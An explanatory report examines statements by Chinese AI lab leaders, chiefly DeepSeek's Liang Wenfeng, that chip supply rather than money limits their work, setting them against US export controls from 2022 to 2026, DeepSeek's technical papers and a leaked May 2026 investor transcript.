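# What Chinese AI lab leaders say about compute as their main constraint

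## What does it mean for compute to be the binding constraint?

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer that bans on shipments of advanced chips were a problem for DeepSeek and that money never had been. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have since made similar remarks. They say they lack compute, which is the computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, that a developer uses to train models, run experiments and serve users. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which ones Nvidia may sell to China.

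Liang was answering a question about fundraising. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the interview, explains that DeepSeek then got all its money from High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund that had been Liang's main venture, and had no plans to raise money. His remark is narrower than it sounds on its own, because he was speaking for one lab with a rich parent, at one point in the history of the chip rules, and didn't say what the lab wanted the chips for.

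### Training, inference and research

Training compute is the computation used to produce a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses for each piece of output) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Doubling both quadruples the compute required. A big run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so slow links between them leave chips idle.

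Inference compute is used to run the finished model for users. Each token takes only about 2 × N operations, but these are repeated for every token of every answer, so the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers they request. Unlike training, inference can run on small groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model and work independently, so an operator can spread them across many sites. To generate each token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory, so speed is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic.

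Labs use research compute for experiments that may never become a product, such as trial runs of a new design, comparisons of training data, and runs that fail. Customers don't notice when a lab cuts it, so a lab under pressure can look healthy for quite a while before the damage shows up a model or two later.

A lab can have enough compute for one purpose but too little for another. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it is an H100 (one of Nvidia's main AI chips) with fewer cores, optimised for inference and memory bandwidth. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, which suits both large-scale training and inference. A lab with many H20s could therefore serve many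 users and still struggle to train its next model.

A lab with a good training cluster can also run out of inference compute when its app suddenly becomes popular. It then has to limit usage or take machines away from its researchers. Because chips can move between uses, a shortage in one tends to cause a shortage in another. When an executive says the company lacks compute, it helps to know which use they mean.

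### A lab with more money than chips

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most directly, because more of the other inputs would help little without more of it. Simple arithmetic for a hypothetical lab, using round numbers, can show whether chips or money is the binding constraint.

Suppose the lab has $300 million to spend on chips this year. Each chip costs $30,000, including its share of the servers and cabling. Export rules and scarce supply mean that sellers will deliver at most 4,000. The lab gets whichever is smaller, the number it can pay for or the number it can find:

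chips = min(budget ÷ price, delivery cap)

| Situation | Chips the money would buy | Chips sellers will deliver | Chips the lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, $300 million | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Budget doubles to $600 million | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cap rises to 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cap disappears | 10,000 | no limit | 10,000 |
| Budget falls to $90 million | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

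At the starting point, the lab spends $120 million and has $180 million left over. Another $300 million from an investor would not get it any more chips, but a seller with 1,000 more chips would let it expand its stock by a quarter using money it already has.

The last row describes a lab that cannot afford even the chips on offer. Its founder may complain about a chip shortage just as much, and the lab does have too few chips. But lifting export controls wouldn't help it unless chip prices also fell, because it needs an investor. An outsider can identify a lab limited by supply rather than money by looking for cash it wanted to spend on chips and couldn't, or for orders that nobody filled.

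The first lab can still train any model under the cap, but training takes longer. If a model needs 5,000 chips for four months, or 20,000 chip-months, the run takes five months with 4,000 chips, a minor delay of one month.

Now suppose the lab wants to train a model with twice the active parameters on twice as much text. By the rule of thumb above, that takes four times the compute, or 80,000 chip-months. With the capped 4,000 chips, training would take twenty months, by which time competitors would probably have newer models. To finish in four months, the lab would need 20,000 chips, which cost $600 million. Even if the cap were removed completely, the lab's $300 million would buy only 10,000 chips, enough to finish in eight months, and finishing sooner would take more money.

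"Money is not the problem" is therefore always a statement about a model of a certain size. A founder can honestly say it one year and look for investors two years later. That may or may not be what happened at DeepSeek, but the company did acquire outside investors. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* describes a conversation between Liang and DeepSeek's investors on 20 May 2026.

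The example has a hard cap, but real labs can get some chips beyond theirs. Suppose resellers offer extra chips at $60,000 each, double the normal price. The lab can then spend the rest of its budget, $180 million, on 3,000 more chips, for a total of 7,000. Extra money buys compute again, at half the usual rate. Renting chips in a foreign data centre can have the same effect, and so can buying Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, if they do less work for the same money. The strict claim, that extra money buys a Chinese lab no compute, is therefore hard to believe for most of the period since 2022. The more modest claim, that a dollar buys a Chinese lab less compute than it buys an American one, depends on much weaker assumptions.

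### The US controls, October 2022 to November 2026

The cap comes largely from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. BIS has changed the cap several times, not always in the same direction.

- October 2022: BIS released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for China, which by the Congressional Research Service's account differed in having slower links between chips, 400 gigabytes a second where the originals had 600. DeepSeek used the H800.
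- October 2023: BIS closed that gap by looking at a chip's total processing performance and at how densely the chip packs it. Nvidia (2023) told its shareholders that the A800 and H800 were now among the chips that needed a licence. Nvidia announced the H20 the following month.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) went after the supply chain. BIS put China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which makes it harder for Chinese firms to build substitutes for Nvidia's products.
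- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would also have limited Chinese access to chips through third countries and cloud services. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer had buyers for. Washington began to issue licences in July, and in August it approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's results for the quarter included no H20 revenue from China.
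- January 2026: BIS opened a path for the H200. Until then it had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that to case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips, provided that an independent US laboratory tests them and that China receives no more than half as many as US customers do.
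- November 2026: A rule in force since the 19th requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China.

President Trump announced H200 sales to China in December 2025, with a 25% cut for the US government. The administration then collected that cut as an import tariff while the chips passed through the United States for testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In late February, a US official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. Even then, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case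 import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), though Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200. As of early December 2026, the H800 and H20 still need licences, and Nvidia is not shipping the H200 to China, although there is a licensing policy for it.

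The November 2026 rule deals with renting chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often use the same chip over the internet by renting it from another company's data centre abroad. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this loophole. Buying chips for its own foreign subsidiary did not avoid the controls. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) restated in May that such sales had needed a licence since November 2023.

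The Morrison Foerster law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for renting at 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up over a data centre or a group of linked ones. The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 15,832 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. That is enough for a fair amount of research and modest inference, but leaves very little room for a large training run. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

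The dates of the remarks affect how to read them. When Liang spoke in July 2024, Chinese labs could still buy H20s without a licence but had lost access to the H800 nine months earlier. They could legally buy a decent new chip for inference but no comparable one for training, so the "bans" at that point mostly restricted training and the research that needs similar hardware. The leaders from Qwen, Tencent and Zhipu spoke in January 2026, the month Washington eased its H200 policy and about seven months before anyone in China received an H200 under the new policy.

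### Who the speakers are

The labs differ in who funds them and whether they own their machines, and both differences change how a shortage affects them. A lab that owns its machines runs into the cap when it places an order, while a lab that rents faces a higher price or a waiting list at a cloud company, which may belong to a competitor.

| Company | Speakers, with role at the time | Where the money comes from | Compute |
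|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive | High-Flyer; outside investors by May 2026 | Owns, building on High-Flyer's clusters |
| Alibaba | Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), technical lead of the Qwen models; Eddie Wu, chief executive | Alibaba's own businesses and borrowing | Owns, and rents to others through Alibaba Cloud |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist; Martin Lau, president | Tencent's games, advertising and other businesses | Mostly owns, leases some |
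| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist | Investors; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Mostly rents |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive | Private investors, among them Alibaba | Mostly rents |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive | Investors; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Mostly rents |

DeepSeek is unusual because it started with both money and chips. High-Flyer set it up as a separate company in 2023 to work on large models, as Liang explained in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The fund had 10,000 A100s, a stock that, according to ChinaTalk's translation, no other Chinese company outside the big technology groups could match. Liang therefore had less reason than most founders to flatter investors, at least in 2024. Alibaba and Tencent have far more money than any of the start-ups, but they must divide their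 chips among cloud customers, existing products and their own model teams, so a researcher at either company can be short of compute even when the company as a whole is not.

Lin Junyang, whose remarks date from January 2026, no longer speaks for Qwen. According to EqualOcean, Lin announced the resignation on X on 4 March 2026, and several core members of the team, including Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left at about the same time.

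## What did Liang Wenfeng say between 2023 and 2025?

By January 2025 Liang had given only two media interviews, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. Both were with Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business publisher 36Kr. Between the interviews, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H800 to China, and Liang's account of what DeepSeek lacked changed considerably.

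### May 2023: DeepSeek had the chips

The first interview appeared on 23 May 2023, the month High-Flyer gave DeepSeek its name. The journalist for 暗涌Waves wrote in the introduction that Chinese cloud companies had too few high-performance chips, and that by one count no more than five companies in the country, High-Flyer among them, owned over 10,000. High-Flyer had spent about 200 million yuan on a first supercomputer with 1,100 chips, then 1 billion yuan on a second, which held the A100s it had stockpiled in 2021, a year before the first US export controls.

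Liang didn't mention export controls in that interview. When the journalist asked whether High-Flyer had been building up a reserve of compute since 2012, Liang answered that for researchers "the thirst for compute is never-ending", because small experiments make them want to run larger ones. He was describing researchers wanting more compute however much they have, rather than a shortage.

Liang said DeepSeek would need a lot of computing power because it was doing research. A company that only wanted to copy an existing model, he said, could do so cheaply by working from published papers and training it in a few tries. Research involved "all kinds of experiments and comparisons", so it took more computing power and better people.

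DeepSeek had no outside money, and the journalist asked how it could keep going in a business that took $300 million to enter. Liang said that he was talking to possible funders, but that venture capitalists wanted commercial products and a way to cash out, so a lab that put research first would struggle to get their money. He added that DeepSeek had computing power and engineers, which in the translation are "equivalent to half the chips". The chips are gambling chips, so he meant that DeepSeek already had half of what it needed to compete, including compute.

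Liang said High-Flyer had an adequate research budget and could, if necessary, redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year, so this wasn't a funding crisis. Still, it doesn't quite fit with the word "never" in what he said fourteen months later.

### July 2024: a question about investors

In the second interview, published on 17 July 2024, the journalist asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. Liang said it had no plans to do so in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in ChinaTalk's translation, and the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". The other English translation, by Cosmia Nebula, has "the embargo on high-end chips", with the same contrast.

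Liang was asked about money, and he explained that he didn't want an investor because he thought more money would not solve a problem caused by a ban on chips. He did not rank chips above talent, data or ideas, or claim that DeepSeek would match OpenAI if the bans went away.

Other parts of the interview support what he said about money. Liang said DeepSeek set its prices slightly above cost, so it did not lose money serving customers, while the big companies had fallen into a subsidy war.

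Liang's remarks about chips are harder to interpret, because he also said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use chips from the training cluster at any time, without approval. A lab with a severe shortage of research compute would normally ration it. Perhaps the team was small enough to run its everyday experiments on the chips it had, and the bans were a problem only for the much larger training runs Liang had in mind. He did say that most of his energy was going into the next generation of models. But he didn't say how many chips DeepSeek had or how many it wanted.

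The journalist then suggested that building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might require alliances that bring in more investment. Liang said that more investment did not mean more innovation, or the big firms would already have monopolised it. This is a good argument that money was not the missing ingredient, but it is nearly as good an argument that chips were not either, since China's biggest technology companies also had large stocks of chips and had not monopolised innovation.

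### The fourfold estimate

Earlier in the same interview, Liang estimated how inefficient Chinese labs were. The journalist had asked why DeepSeek designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies copied Llama, the model Meta publishes for anyone to use. Liang said Llama was about two generations behind the frontier in training efficiency and running cost. When the journalist asked what caused the gap, he gave two reasons.

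One was model structure and training dynamics, meaning the design of the network and how it learns over the course of a run. Liang thought that the best Chinese work might be behind the best international work by a factor of two, so a Chinese lab would use twice the compute for the same result. The other was data efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of text. Here too he suspected a factor of two: twice the training data, and twice the compute to process it. Together they give his estimate:

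2 (structure and training) × 2 (data) = 4 times the compute

If the hypothetical lab, limited to 4,000 chips, used methods a quarter as efficient, it would need twenty months instead of five to train a model that was no better.

By this estimate, a lab with the weaker methods would need four times the compute even if its chips were identical to OpenAI's. Lifting the export controls would let it buy more chips but would not make its methods more efficient. Better methods could make 4,000 chips as useful as 16,000 without any imports. Liang said DeepSeek was trying to keep closing these gaps, and it had made some progress on efficiency. According to the interview's introduction, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model must hold in memory about the text it is working on, cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual design's.

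The estimate has since taken on a different meaning. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Liang as saying that US chip restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power. CSIS attributes the difference to training on the H800 rather than the H100. The numbers match Liang's answer of July 2024, but in that answer he blamed model structure, training and data, and did not mention chips. The CSIS account therefore presents his criticism of Chinese engineering as evidence that the controls work.

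A long chip shortage might indirectly slow the development of methods that would make the shortage easier to bear. Labs learn better methods by running experiments, and experiments take chips, as Liang had said in 2023. This is a reasonable guess, but Liang did not make that argument when he gave the estimate, and he did not explain how he had arrived at the two factors of two. They are best taken as an experienced engineer's rough estimate of the gap.

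### Confidence and talent

Liang also said China was behind because its innovators lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to produce something new. The journalist had remarked that innovation was an extravagant choice for a Chinese company, because not every company could afford to do research before thinking about revenue. Liang replied that what Chinese innovation lacked was "definitely not capital", pointing to the size of China's economy and the profits of ByteDance and Tencent.

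Liang's remarks about confidence and chips don't conflict, because they concerned different companies. His remark about confidence described Chinese technology companies in general. When ChatGPT came out, he said, investors and big companies alike thought the gap was too wide and chose to build applications instead. More H100s would have let those companies run more copies of somebody else's design, but would not have changed that choice. His remark about chips concerned DeepSeek, which had already chosen to do frontier research and believed it knew how to organise it, so a shortage of chips could hold that research back.

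Liang gave a similar explanation for part of the chip shortage. A US ban does less damage if a Chinese supplier can fill the gap, but he said many Chinese chips were struggling because their developers lacked a technical community and worked from second-hand information. He credited Nvidia's lead to a whole Western industry that could see the next generation of technology coming.

The two diagnoses conflict if either has to explain the whole gap between China and the United States, because more chips will mostly produce more imitation if imitation is the problem, and better management won't help much if the problem is a lack of chips. In 2024 Liang leaned towards imitation as the explanation. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years people often spoke of. By 2026 he seems to have moved a long way towards blaming the lack of chips. In the unconfirmed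 minutes behind Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributes even the differences in talent to compute.

### What Liang reportedly told Li Qiang

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad. The same day, Liang went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, for a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* has a translation of state broadcaster CCTV's report on the meeting. Li wanted comments on the draft Government Work Report, the premier's annual policy statement, rather than on chips in particular. Liang was one of nine speakers and the only one from a company that built large language models. The others included two bankers, a champion gymnast and the deputy director of the National Library.

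According to the Wall Street Journal, Liang told Li that Chinese companies were working to catch up, but that American restrictions on exports of advanced chips were still a bottleneck. The newsletter Sinocism quoted the Journal's report a few days later.

The symposium took place behind closed doors, so readers could not check the Journal's account of the speech. "Bottleneck" may be the reporters' word rather than Liang's. CCTV reported that the speakers praised the government's handling of a difficult year and shared their views on current problems, but it reported no remarks about chips. This is only weak evidence against the Journal's account, since CCTV condensed nine speeches into a few sentences and gave no individual speaker's views. Li's published reply was also general. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) quotes him calling for "breakthroughs in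 key core technologies".

The reported remark is believable, mainly because Liang had said much the same in public six months earlier. In 2024 he had described a problem "for us", meaning DeepSeek, but now he was apparently speaking for Chinese companies in general, to an official with influence over industrial policy and state money.

Less than a month later, Liang attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with technology executives on 17 February. According to CSIS, Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei told Xi there that he was less worried about China's lack of advanced chips because of breakthroughs by Huawei and its partners. If both reports are accurate, Liang, whose company buys chips, told China's top leaders that the bottleneck remained, and within four weeks Ren, whose company sells them, said it was easing.

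### What DeepSeek's researchers wrote

DeepSeek's technical papers are more useful than a second-hand account of a speech because other researchers can check at least some of what is in them. The best-known figure, from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024, is the estimated $5.576 million cost of training V3, the model underneath R1. Training took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The cluster had 2,048 chips, so the training would have taken about 57 days using all of them.

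That is about a fifth of the number of A100s High-Flyer had bought in 2021, so DeepSeek could evidently train a strong model without an enormous cluster. But the researchers said the figure left out their earlier experiments on designs and data. A shortage of this research compute, which Liang had called expensive in 2023, could do damage that wouldn't show up in the cost of the final run.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a hardware paper by the company's engineers, describes how they worked around the H800's slower links. V3 consists of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different machines, which creates a lot of traffic, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. The paper presents this as designing a model and its hardware together, which is accurate, but it was also a way to cope with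 a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy US rules.

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper of January 2025 reports that distillation, here training small models on R1's outputs, was effective and economical. But its researchers thought that going beyond the current limits of intelligence might still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), both of which take more compute.

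DeepSeek was most direct about compute in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the report it published in December 2025. The report's closing passage on limitations says the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading closed models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations and so less compute used in training. DeepSeek planned to close the gap by putting more compute into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

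The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper lists two other weaknesses. V3.2 usually needed more tokens than a model such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro to give an answer of the same quality, and it was still behind the best models on complex tasks. The need for extra tokens is more like the inefficiency Liang complained about in 2024 than a shortage of chips, because a less efficient way of reasoning uses more inference compute on every question, whatever hardware it runs on.

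The sentence about training compute is the strongest evidence from DeepSeek in this period. In it, the researchers name a specific defect, tie it to one kind of compute and propose a remedy. The admission is also mildly embarrassing, as a company gains little by telling customers that its new model knows less than competitors' models. The researchers did not explain why they had used less compute, and they mentioned neither export controls nor money. It may have been partly a choice. In the same report, they criticised developers of open models for spending too little compute on post-training, the later stage that improves a model's reasoning and behaviour, and said that their own spending on it had exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. A lab with plenty of chips could also have decided to improve an existing base model for a year before training a new one.

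## What did Liang Wenfeng tell investors in May 2026?

Around 20 May 2026, Liang spent almost four hours on a video call with DeepSeek's first outside investors. According to a transcript that leaked two months later, he told them that the biggest gap between DeepSeek and its American competitors was compute, and that he doubted he could find enough chips to spend their money on. The transcript has far more figures than his public interviews. DeepSeek has not confirmed that he said any of this.

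### The leak

The transcript began circulating in the Chinese AI industry on the night of 22 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of its most quotable lines. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published the text the next morning. According to the editors' note in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), the text came from a PDF dated 20 May, which somebody had made by running speech recognition on a recording and having an AI tidy up the output. The PDF did not separate the speakers. The editors had not heard the recording, and they warned that names, numbers and wording could be wrong.

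There is good evidence that the meeting took place and that the transcript is a record of it. On 22 May, long before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang was telling investors research would come before commercial products. This is also the transcript's main theme, though a forger could have worked from that report. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) provides better evidence. 李 and 温 obtained the record for the newspaper National Business Daily and had an institution that invested in DeepSeek check it. The institution said the meeting had taken place in May and the content was genuine. An investor would know, but this one is anonymous, and it vouched for the document as a whole rather than for each number.

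DeepSeek's reaction also suggests that the transcript is real. On 25 July, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company had told prospective investors in a second funding round that it was suspending the deal. Bloomberg's sources attributed this partly to Liang's frustration at seeing his comments online. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says he was reportedly furious and also pushed back plans for a stock market listing. He could simply have denied a forgery, though it might have made him just as angry. DeepSeek did not answer questions from National Business Daily or immediately reply to Bloomberg. In October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still cited a report that the company had not officially confirmed the transcript. DeepSeek would be expected to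 stay silent if the transcript is accurate and embarrassing. In the transcript, a host asks the investors not to pass on figures, including the number of chips.

So the file probably gives the substance of what Liang said, but often not his exact words. In one exchange, an investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and "Office". These are almost certainly Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models, since another investor asks about matching "O4.7". The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works that published some of the questions and answers in English, instead has a note describing MILES as DeepSeek's own training software.

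Some of the numbers are consistent with each other, which would be unlikely if speech recognition had garbled numbers at random. Liang says that a very large training run would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, which is four Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip. Elsewhere he gives the same ratio, saying that 16,000 of the Huawei chips are worth 4,000 of Nvidia's. He also says that DeepSeek's prices recover the cost of a machine in ten months and bring in six times what it cost. At that rate, bringing in six times the cost takes 60 months, which matches the five-year lifetime he gives Nvidia's chips in a separate answer.

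Most people who read the talk in English read a translation of an edited Chinese version. Tencent Technology, the technology news desk of a company that had just invested in DeepSeek, edited the record into 118 remarks sorted by topic. Wu translated these and added notes in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. Sorting the remarks removed some context. For example, Wu complains that Liang doesn't name the chips when he says four Huawei cards equal one of Nvidia's, but he does name them in the full text. Sinocism (2026) posted the AI model Claude's translation of a different Chinese edit. All these versions come from one recording, and perhaps from one file, so their agreement on a figure doesn't make it more likely that Liang said it.

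### Compute as the cause of every other gap

In the minutes that Yicai saw, Liang traces "all the differences we see in talent, model capabilities, and applications" to compute. The Chinese text printed by 李 and 温 is softer. In it, Liang begins with "we might think" and says the differences "can be regarded as" coming from compute, which makes the remark one way of looking at the gap. Wu keeps only the second hedge. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) goes further and describes compute as the one thing keeping China's top labs from catching up.

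Liang explained his claim about talent by saying that researchers get better by running experiments. Chinese researchers have fewer chips, so they run fewer experiments and fall behind as a group. He said that China has plenty of able people and that a little under half of the very best stay in the country. He had not linked methods to chips in this way in July 2024, when he made his fourfold estimate of Chinese inefficiency.

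Liang offered no evidence for how large this effect is, and some of his other remarks suggest that compute doesn't explain everything. He complained that too many Chinese companies were building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. In The Low Down's translation, he says that the US has perhaps three such companies and can concentrate its resources, while China divides its resources among many. Putting the same chips into three or four labs would give each of them more compute, regardless of US policy. He also said that time, rather than money or chips, was holding back the labelling of high-quality training data. Wu objects that the claim about compute is least convincing for applications, because more compute doesn't by itself help a legal AI find the right evidence or persuade a doctor to sign off on its results.

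Liang appeared to contradict himself about resources. Early in the talk, he told the investors that the one thing DeepSeek could not compromise on was keeping its team together. He said that if nobody left, DeepSeek would certainly build artificial general intelligence, and that neither money nor resources were a problem. Later he called resources the biggest bottleneck. The two statements are compatible if he meant that losing the team could stop DeepSeek from ever succeeding, while a lack of chips would only delay it. He did say that the other difficulties would delay DeepSeek by a year or so at most. A founder with a very long horizon may find that reassuring, but a year's delay matters a great deal when comparing DeepSeek with American labs.

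Liang described a shortage mainly of compute for training and research. In the text printed by 李 and 温, he said that sales to business customers would grow quickly, but that demand, not compute, would eventually limit them. He also did not think chips were holding back DeepSeek's most ambitious research, which was on continual learning, where models keep learning from experience after their training, as a new employee does. According to The Low Down's translation, such exploratory work needs ideas and very few chips. DeepSeek needed chips to test designs for larger models and then to train them. By his account, the company had enough for more experiments at its current model size, but not enough to prepare properly for a model many times larger.

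Researchers' access to chips may have tightened a little since 2024, when Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without approval. He said in the 2026 talk that employees could still spend about half their time on their own projects, but only as long as compute was available, according to ChinaTalk's summary.

### Six months behind, or two years

Within two sentences, Liang said that "we" were 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and two years behind the US. Yicai reported that DeepSeek trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026), published in the Taiwanese technology paper Digitimes, gives the gap as 6 to 18 months and applies it to China's whole AI industry, which "we" could also mean. Wu points out that the figures don't match and advises against using them for exact dates.

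The figure that went with all of them was one-twentieth, the share of American compute with which Liang said DeepSeek had got its results. A lag and a share of compute belong together, because a lab that arrives later can use whatever better methods everyone has found in the meantime. Suppose that DeepSeek is no more efficient than an American lab at any given date. To match a model t years later with a twentieth of the compute, it needs the compute for that level of ability to fall twentyfold in t years. The fall per year is then 20 to the power of 1/t:

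| Lag behind the US model | Fall in the compute required, per year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 400 times |
| 12 months | 20 times |
| 18 months | about 7 times |
| 24 months | about 4.5 times |

A two-year lag would mostly require DeepSeek to keep up with a fast-moving field, while a six-month lag would require it to be much more efficient than its American competitors or to have had help, for instance from distillation. Liang's range therefore covers very different claims about how good DeepSeek is. He seems to have had the longer lags in mind, since he said "one to two years" when he repeated the point. He also attributed the lag to DeepSeek having less compute, which leads it to accept smaller and later models and use the extra time to find cleverer methods.

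Liang wanted to cut the lag to six months and then to three. His target included more compute, although Yicai reports it as an aim that DeepSeek holds despite its limited access to chips, which makes it sound like a promise of even greater efficiency. The Chinese phrase for the share of compute he wanted is 几分之一, "one part in several", which would normally mean between a half and a ninth. Wu translates it as "a fraction", which is a little misleading because a twentieth is also a fraction, but explains in a note that Liang meant a larger share than DeepSeek had. To get from a twentieth to a fifth, DeepSeek would have to quadruple its compute relative to labs that are buying chips as fast as they can.

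### 20,000 chips

Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He expected more large deliveries in the months after the meeting, nearly all from Nvidia. The blurb accompanying 虎嗅网's copy mistakenly gives 20,000 as the total for China, although the summary on the same page attributes the figure to DeepSeek.

"H-series" is vague too, because it includes the weak H20 along with the H100 and H200. An engineer who talks about "H equivalents" probably means the H100, but the transcript isn't clear. If the term does mean the H100, DeepSeek had nearly ten times as many chips as the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3 in 2024.

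Liang's one-twentieth is best taken as a rough impression of the compute behind past models, and the 20,000 H100 equivalents as a count of what DeepSeek had that month. If most of the 20,000 were new, DeepSeek had made its existing models with many fewer. Liang therefore probably didn't mean that an American competitor had twenty times 20,000, or 400,000 H100 equivalents.

Liang said that with these resources, DeepSeek worked out how large a model its chips could train and trained one that size, though he did not think it was large enough. In 李 and 温, he says that he "only" had this many resources. Other copies omit "only", which hardly changes the meaning. He said that American talk about the end of scaling (improving models by making them bigger and training them on more data) did not apply to China, because no Chinese lab had come near the point where scaling might stop working.

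Liang said DeepSeek was working on models with tens of billions of active parameters. With about 50 billion, he said, it could come close to an existing competing model, which from the garbled context seems to be Anthropic's Opus. It would still be well short of that company's larger, unreleased model, presumably Mythos. To match that, DeepSeek might need 150 billion, and in the best case it could start training such a model at the end of 2026. By the usual rule of thumb, going from 50 to 150 billion takes three times the compute on the same amount of text, or nine times if the text grows in proportion.

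All labs, including American ones, fit their models to their resources, so this doesn't by itself show that chips are DeepSeek's binding constraint. Liang's comments about spending are more informative.

### Too much money for the chips on offer

The funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, and valued DeepSeek at about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Sinocism's bilingual text lists the main contributions as 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital, and 1 billion from the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The round closed in late May according to Yicai, and in June according to Fan and Li. 36Kr's English page overstates the funding figures by a factor of ten, an easy translation mistake because Chinese counts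 large sums in units of 100 million.

Liang told the investors he would like to spend all of the money on chips within six months, but this was not realistic. He said that if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion in 2026, its purchasing department would have done superbly. Wu's English version has "twenty billion" without a currency, but it must be yuan (about $3 billion), because $20 billion would be nearly three times the whole round.

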